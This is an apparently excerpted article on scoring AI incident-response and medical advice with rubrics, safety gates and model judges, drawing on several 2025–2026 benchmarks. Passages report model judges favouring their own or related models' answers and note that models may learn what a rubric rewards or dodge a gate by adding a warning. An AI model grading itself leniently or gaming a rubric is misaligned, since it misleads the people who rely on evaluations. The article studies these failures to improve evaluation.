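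Expert checking can still be worth the time. The same review reports that when clinicians checked notes produced by speech recognition, clinically significant errors fell from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. It also warns that omissions are hard to spot. In incident advice, the omission could be an instruction to take a backup or to roll back gradually, so raters should have to state what an answer leaves out.

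Experts are inconsistent as well, but researchers can measure the inconsistency and reduce it with more raters and better information. Overlap scoring is consistent, but it will pass the same harmful answer every time. Forty-five hours is also a modest amount of time to spend checking a system that will advise engineers for months, provided that the team repeats the check when the model or the services change.

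Rating every answer during live incidents is much less practical, because an engineer with time to assess the advice properly may have time to work out the fix. Expert ratings are more useful beforehand, to find out how often an automatic score passes harmful advice and whether any pass mark is safe enough to use.

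## Scoring against context-specific criteria

Experts can't read every answer, but they can decide in advance what a good answer to a particular incident must do and what it must avoid. They can record those decisions in a rubric, which a model judge or another engineer can then apply to thousands of answers. A rubric can also cover what reference answers usually leave out, such as traffic levels and dangerous actions.

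### A rubric for one rollback

Suppose that version 2.4.0 of the login service fails at peak traffic, when the service has little spare capacity. An engineer who knows the service might write these criteria:

| Criterion | Points | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rolls back auth-service | 2 | It is the faulty service |
| Returns it to v2.3.0 | 2 | That was the last stable version |
| Checks the database connection pool | 1 | v2.4.0 leaks connections |
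| Replaces the running copies in stages | 2 | Traffic is at its peak |
| Gives a condition for stopping | 1 | The rollback may make things worse |

The service, the version and the connection check are all in Drammeh's reference. The staged rollout and the stopping condition are criteria because of the traffic. If the same failure happened at night, with plenty of spare capacity, the engineer could drop the staged rollout and mark answers out of 6.

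Suppose a model answers "roll back every copy of auth-service to v2.3.0 at once, then check the database connection pool". The answer earns 5 points out of 8, or 0.63, which passes if the pass mark is 0.5. But nobody could log in while the copies restarted, and the restarted copies would then have to handle peak traffic with empty caches.

To prevent this, the rubric needs a gate, which is a criterion that fails the whole answer when the answer violates it:

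score = G × (points earned ÷ points available)

G is 0 if the answer violates any gate and 1 if it doesn't. Sensible gates for this incident would forbid taking out more copies than the service can spare, changing a different service, or deleting data. The table applies the rubric to six invented answers.

| Answer | Points | Verdict without gates | Verdict with gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged rollback, connection check and stopping condition | 8 | Pass | Pass |
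| The same, "then delete database backups" | 8 | Pass | Fail |
| Rollback of every copy at once, with connection check | 5 | Pass | Fail |
| Staged rollback of the database, with connection check and stopping condition | 4 | Pass | Fail |
| `kubectl rollout undo deployment/auth-service` | 6 | Pass | Pass |
| "Investigate recent changes" | 0 | Fail | Fail |

The kubectl command gets its points for a staged rollout only because Kubernetes replaces copies in batches by default. If the team had changed that setting, the same command would earn 4 points and violate a gate. The grader therefore needs to see the service's settings as well as the answer. Whoever writes the rubric must also decide how to treat answers that don't mention staging, including Drammeh's reference. The gate should probably describe what would happen to the service, so that an answer doesn't fail just for omitting the word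 "gradually".

### Why safety shouldn't be averaged

An alternative to a gate is to make the staged rollout worth more points. The all-at-once rollback scores below 0.5 only if the staged rollout is worth more than 4 points. At 5 points, the all-at-once rollback fails with 5 out of 11, or 0.45. But the staged rollback of the wrong system now scores 7 out of 11, or 0.64, up from 0.50. Giving extra weight to one kind of safety makes it easier for an answer that is unsafe in another way to pass.

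Long rubrics make this worse. If an answer meets every criterion except one, it scores

1 − w ÷ T

where w is the weight of the missing criterion and T is the total number of points. A missing 2-point criterion lowers the score to 0.75 in an 8-point rubric, but only to 0.95 in a 40-point one. Careful authors tend to add criteria, and each one they add makes the safety criterion count for less.

Negative points help, but a fixed penalty has less effect in a rubric with more total points. With a 4-point penalty for replacing every copy at once, the all-at-once rollback scores 1 out of 8 and fails. In a 40-point rubric, the same penalty would lower an answer that lost only the points for staging and the stopping condition from 37 points to 33, a score of 0.83.

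With gates, a single misreading by the grader can fail a good answer. If a grader wrongly applied each gate to 2 per cent of safe answers, and these mistakes were independent, five gates would reject almost 10 per cent of safe answers. Engineers should therefore save gates for serious harm. They should also report the points separately, because a developer will want to know if a failed answer had the right version.

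### Must-mention lists and keyword matching

A rubric can easily become another way of counting words. *AutoSec-RAN* (Mishra, Moore et al., 2026) trains a small language model to advise on attacks against mobile networks. The model gets a question and a short description of the attack. The judge, Gemma-4-31B, also gets a reference answer based on the recorded network traffic, and a rubric that lists concepts a complete answer must mention and terms it must not mention.

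The must-not-mention list contains numbers and log entries from evidence that the model never received, so an answer that includes them suggests that test data has leaked. Despite its name, the list doesn't include forbidden actions, so dangerous advice wouldn't trigger it.

The judge grades each answer from 0 to 1 on several measures, three of which go into the overall score:

overall = 0.3 × faithfulness + 0.5 × correctness + 0.2 × actionability

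Faithfulness means not making things up. The pass mark is 0.70, so an answer with full marks for faithfulness and actionability can pass with a correctness score of only 0.4. This is still stricter than Drammeh's formula, under which an answer could pass with a correctness score of zero.

In one of the paper's examples, the model had to say how to defend against an attack in which the direction recorded inside data packets didn't match the direction they were travelling. It sensibly recommended IPsec, a way of protecting network traffic. But it also recommended mutual TLS, which doesn't suit that part of the network, and left out the most direct defence, checking the recorded direction. The answer still scored 0.81 and passed.

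The same answer scored 0.67 for coverage of the must-mention list. It cited two standards documents but didn't mention the direction field, so the list probably had three items. If so, naming a document earned as much credit as naming the main defence would have. Mishra and colleagues leave coverage out of the overall score, though they do so because the lists vary in length and detail.

Must-mention lists bring keyword matching back when the items are names or topics. Suppose the list for the login failure was "auth-service", "v2.3.0", "gradual rollout" and "connection pool". The answer "skip the gradual rollout and the connection pool check, and put every copy of auth-service on v2.3.0 now" mentions all four. Banning the phrase "all at once" would penalize the sound advice "don't replace the copies all at once". A model judge might detect a problem with the answer, but it would have to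 ignore its instructions to mark the answer down, because every item on the list is mentioned. It is safer to write each item as a statement about what the answer tells the engineer to do, such as "tells the engineer to replace the copies in stages".

### Grading repair plans after a cyberattack

*SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a rubric that is closer to what is needed to score incident advice. The researchers attacked ten servers and saved copies of their disks. An AI agent gets a disk copy and the security alerts, then writes reports on what happened and a plan to repair the server. Security experts wrote the rubric's 280 checkpoints, each about one specific problem on one server.

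A checkpoint has up to three marks for detecting the problem and up to two for the plan. One plan mark is for a technically correct repair, and the other is for completeness, which includes checking that the repair worked and considering its side effects. Under the judge's instructions, the plan score becomes 0 if the plan includes an operation that could lose data or disrupt a service "without flagging the risk".

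All 23 models scored lower on planning than on detection. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best averages, 79.0 per cent for detection and 65.7 for planning, while GPT-5.5 scored 70.7 and 36.0. According to Wang and colleagues, most of this gap comes from incomplete repairs, not wrong ones. On one server, almost no plan included a check that the company's legitimate application would survive the clean-up. On another, the right repair was to remove anonymous administrator access, but few models warned that this could also lock out legitimate users. Counting the words a plan shares with a short reference repair would probably miss both omissions.

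The gate has a limited effect because it seems to apply to one checkpoint at a time. It prevents averaging within a checkpoint, but the researchers then average over all the checkpoints for that server. In the sample results that accompany the judge's instructions, 17 checkpoints have plan marks, so setting one of them to 0 would lower the plan score by at most 6 percentage points.

An answer can also avoid the gate by mentioning the risk, which is reasonable if an engineer reads the plan before acting on it. But under the instructions for the Windows servers, the model must assume that another AI agent will run every command immediately, and a warning may not stop that agent. Those instructions handle the danger better by requiring the model to label each step as automatic, needing approval or blocked. They also forbid it from writing out any command that would cut off the administrators'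 access.

Wang and colleagues then gave some models a general routine for investigating attacks, with templates for the reports and repair plans. GPT-5.4's planning score on one server rose from 26 to 83 per cent. The plans probably improved, but some of the gain may have come from the model learning what the rubric rewards.

### HealthBench and its successors

The best-known rubrics of this kind are in HealthBench, a test of medical advice that OpenAI released in 2025. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) reports that HealthBench has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 different criteria. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that physicians wrote the criteria, which cover matters such as factual accuracy and appropriate escalation.

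Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. In the scoring that *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes, a judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and a program adds up the points for the criteria met. The program then divides the total by the positive points available and averages the results over the conversations. Points lost for harm can push an answer's score below zero, but they don't automatically fail it. An answer that earned all 50 available points but lost 10 for a dangerous recommendation would still score 0.80.

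Physicians evidently think a good rubric needs to list many things an answer should avoid. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench's criteria to grade 3,474 of the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results. Of the 41,180 criteria that applied, 12,218 (about 30 per cent) described content to avoid, whereas Drammeh's nine-word reference describes none.

Negative criteria are awkward to grade because the judge has to answer "true" when the bad behaviour is present. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), a mental health version of HealthBench, reproduces the grader's instructions, which explain this. Under the same instructions, an answer must generally meet every part of a criterion. An incident rubric with the criterion "rolls back auth-service and checks the connection pool" would therefore give no credit for the rollback alone, so the two actions should be separate criteria.

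*PatientAgentBench* (2026) limits averaging in a different way. Its scale for conversation quality is cumulative, so an assistant reaches a level only if it also meets the requirements of all the lower ones. A similar scale for incident advice could put "does no serious harm" at the bottom and "includes a stopping condition" near the top, so that detail couldn't make up for a dangerous step. The benchmark also gives a 4 to a conversation too short to assess, reserving 5 for quality the assistant has shown. That rule wouldn't suit operations, because an incident plan too vague to assess shouldn't get a high mark by default.

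### Severity that depends on context

A mistake that is trivial in one case can be fatal in another. *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of bleomycin, a chemotherapy drug that can leave a patient's lungs sensitive to high levels of oxygen indefinitely. Anaesthetists routinely give patients extra oxygen during an operation, but this can cause severe lung scarring in someone who took bleomycin, even years earlier. Many of the reported cases were fatal.

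Leaving an old prescription out of a summary of a patient's history would usually do little harm. But if the prescription was for bleomycin and the patient is about to have a general anaesthetic, the omission could be fatal. A word count would treat the two omissions alike, and so would a rubric with a fixed penalty for "omits a past medicine".

In a demonstration by Clegg and colleagues, one AI agent acts as the anaesthetist and writes a summary of a patient's risks. Other agents act as specialists and write their own summaries, and a model judge compares them. The judge gives 30 per cent of the marks for covering the risks in the specialist's summary, 30 per cent for critical items, 20 per cent for correctness and specificity, and 10 per cent each for priorities and recommended actions. Missing one critical item caps the critical-items score at 0.40.

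That limit isn't enough. Suppose the anaesthetist's summary covers nine of the specialist's ten risks, but the tenth is critical, and everything else is perfect. The total is

100 × (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.4) = 79

which counts as "medium" agreement. The researchers therefore added a limit on the whole score. If the summary misses a major item, the total can't exceed 69, which counts as "low", and a person has to review the case.

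Clegg and colleagues are sceptical of their own design. If the anaesthetist and the specialist both overlook the bleomycin, no limit applies and their agreement looks excellent. Clegg and colleagues also found that the judge's explanation of its arithmetic didn't match its instructions, and they recommend leaving calculations to ordinary software. They doubt that specificity always deserves marks, since an anaesthetist who reads "low oxygen" may not need the exact figure. The paper is an argument about design and reports no error rates, so it doesn't show that the system is safe.

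Context also mattered for the advice on health and money that Kempermann and colleagues studied. Safety ratings fell by two points out of seven once the judge saw that a person was highly vulnerable. Up to half of that drop may reflect the researchers' own assumption, because their prompt allowed the judge to subtract a point for highly vulnerable people and add one for people with strong resources.

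The researchers also tested whether people could solve the problem by saying more about themselves. They added up to five facts, such as income or health, to each question. The rating of the advice for the most vulnerable people rose from 3 to almost 4, but a judge that couldn't see their full profile still rated the advice about one point higher. For incident advice, this suggests that giving the model more context is worthwhile, but that the grader also needs the full context.

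Their scoring rules also avoid simple averaging. If the possible harm is severe enough, the overall rating should be only 2 or 3, however unlikely it is, although good safeguards can add a point. Under this kind of rule, a small chance of losing all the backups would greatly lower an answer's rating.

### Sending disagreements to people

Clegg and colleagues propose using several evaluators and having a person review critical cases when the evaluators disagree. This could take a lot of experts' time. In *SecRespond*, three model judges scored every checkpoint, and each pair gave the same score on 72 to 75 per cent of them, so the three must have disagreed on between 28 and 41 per cent.

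It would make sense to review only the disagreements that affect safety. Suzuki, Katsumata and colleagues (2025) did roughly this with human raters in *AnswerCarefully*, a test of Japanese models' answers to sensitive questions. On their five-point scale, any answer with a safety violation gets 1 or 2, however helpful it is. If some of the three raters gave an answer 2 or less and others gave it 3 or more, or if their scores differed by at least two points, the person who wrote the guidelines decided. In an incident rubric, the equivalent would be to call an engineer whenever the judges disagree about a gate. Engineers would still need to read a random sample of the other answers, in case all the judges made the same mistake.

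### Agreement between model judges and experts

Some model judges match experts closely. Wang and colleagues had a security expert mark ten agents' work on each of 60 checkpoints without seeing the judges' scores. The correlation between the expert's marks and the judges' was 0.96, and the average difference was 0.15 points. The judges were slightly stricter than the expert.

This is strong evidence that the judges could apply the rubric, but with only one expert, the test couldn't show how much experts differ. The expert also used the same rubric, so the test couldn't show whether the rubric was missing something. 98 per cent of the marks were within one point of each other, which is less impressive for plans, where one point is half the total.

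Judging medical answers is harder. HealthBench's developers compare judges' verdicts with physicians' using macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for criteria the answer met and one for criteria it didn't. A judge that marks every criterion as met therefore can't score above 0.5. Pombal and colleagues tested five judges, and all scored above 0.6, which they describe as within the range that HealthBench's developers consider solid. That isn't very high, but the physicians themselves disagreed in more than a fifth of cases.

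As in the warranty study, similar rankings don't guarantee similar pass rates. Mishra and colleagues had two further models mark the same 313 answers.

| | Gemma-4-31B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.713 | 0.728 | 0.776 |
| Answers passed | 53.7% | 76.0% | 74.4% |
| Mitigation answers passed | 87.5% | 100% | 98.2% |

The judges' rankings correlated at 0.77 to 0.80, and the average scores of Gemma and the smaller Qwen model differed by only 0.015. But the Qwen model passed about 70 more answers than Gemma, including all 56 mitigations. Mishra and colleagues say they set the pass mark at the lowest quality a trained analyst would find useful, but they leave comparison with experts to future work, so we can't yet tell which judge's pass rate is most accurate.

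### Judges that favour their own answers

A detailed rubric might seem to stop model judges from favouring their own answers, but Pombal and colleagues found that it doesn't. They used tests where a program can check whether an answer meets each criterion, and measured the bias as a ratio:

bias = share of its own failures that a judge passes ÷ average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

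A ratio of 1 means no bias. The table shows five of the twelve judges. For HealthBench, where no program can check the answers, the researchers used a majority vote of five models as the standard.

| Judge | Accuracy on programming criteria | Bias on programming criteria | Bias on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 20.2 | 1.54 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 91% | 6.0 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 1.8 | 0.93 |
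| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 1.3 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77% | 1.0 | 1.10 |

GPT-5 was the most accurate judge of programs and also the most biased toward its own. Some of this measured bias probably reflects its accuracy, because the bias ratio divides by how often a judge passes other models' failed programs, and GPT-5 rarely passed them. GPT-5 may also have missed mistakes in its own programs for the same reason that it made them. Whatever the cause, a developer who used GPT-5 to grade GPT-5 would get too many false passes.

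On HealthBench, the bias changed models' scores by up to 10 points and was worse for negative criteria than for positive ones. This is a problem for incident rubrics, where forbidden actions are negative criteria and a mistake in scoring one could let a dangerous answer pass.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports similar results for medical questions. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. For seven of the eight judges, this bias persisted without the rubric, so they weren't simply rewarding answers that fitted its criteria. Telling the judges which model had written each answer reduced the bias by about 8 per cent, so hiding the names is not much of a safeguard. The judges also favoured answers from other models in their own family about as much as they favoured their own.

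Not every study clearly shows judges favouring their own or related models. In *SecRespond*, no judge gave noticeably higher scores to models from its own family. Edwards and colleagues say that GPT-4o and Cohere's model favoured their own policy recommendations, but the results are mixed. When the prompt included an example, GPT-4o gave Cohere's recommendations an average of 2.34 out of 3 and its own 2.14.

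A judge from a different model family can still be connected to the model it scores. Mishra and colleagues chose Gemma partly because it wasn't related to the Mistral model they were testing, but Gemma had also written the material they used to train that model. Gemma was still the strictest of their three judges on average. Pombal and colleagues found that a vote among judges from several families reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, and that low agreement between judges helps show which criteria are prone to bias.

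### Prompts, wording and reference answers

A judge's verdict also depends on how the prompt presents the rubric. Pombal and colleagues found slightly more bias when judges saw one criterion at a time than when they saw all the criteria together. Kempermann and colleagues rewrote their prompt repeatedly because early versions led the judge to misread the scale or favour certain scores. That was sensible, but without experts' ratings for comparison, researchers who rewrite a prompt until the results look right may get the results they expected.

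Clegg and colleagues cite earlier research in which prompt changes and answers worded to mislead the judge made verdicts unstable. Judges can also favour longer or more neatly organized answers. Mishra and colleagues tried to limit such effects by always presenting the question, reference, answer and rubric in the same order. A fixed order makes any effect of position the same for every answer but doesn't remove the effect.

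The rubric itself can make wording matter too much. Under *SecRespond*'s gate, adding "this may disrupt the service" to a dangerous step could keep the plan from losing marks, even though the step hasn't changed. Engineers could test a judge for this by giving it several versions of the all-at-once rollback, including a blunt one, a long one with headings, and one described as "safe for peak traffic", all of which should fail.

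A reference answer can help a judge considerably. In Suzuki and colleagues' study, GPT-4's ratings correlated with the average of three human raters at 0.505 without a reference answer and 0.667 with one. Pairs of human raters correlated with each other at 0.666 to 0.698, so the reference brought the judge close to human level. That version of GPT-4 is long out of date, and newer judges may gain less.

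Their references were also easier to rely on than those for incidents, because the right response to a request for help with a crime doesn't depend on the time of day, whereas the right way to roll back a service might. The reference should therefore come with the rubric and the state of the service, and the prompt should make clear that the gates take priority over similarity to the reference.
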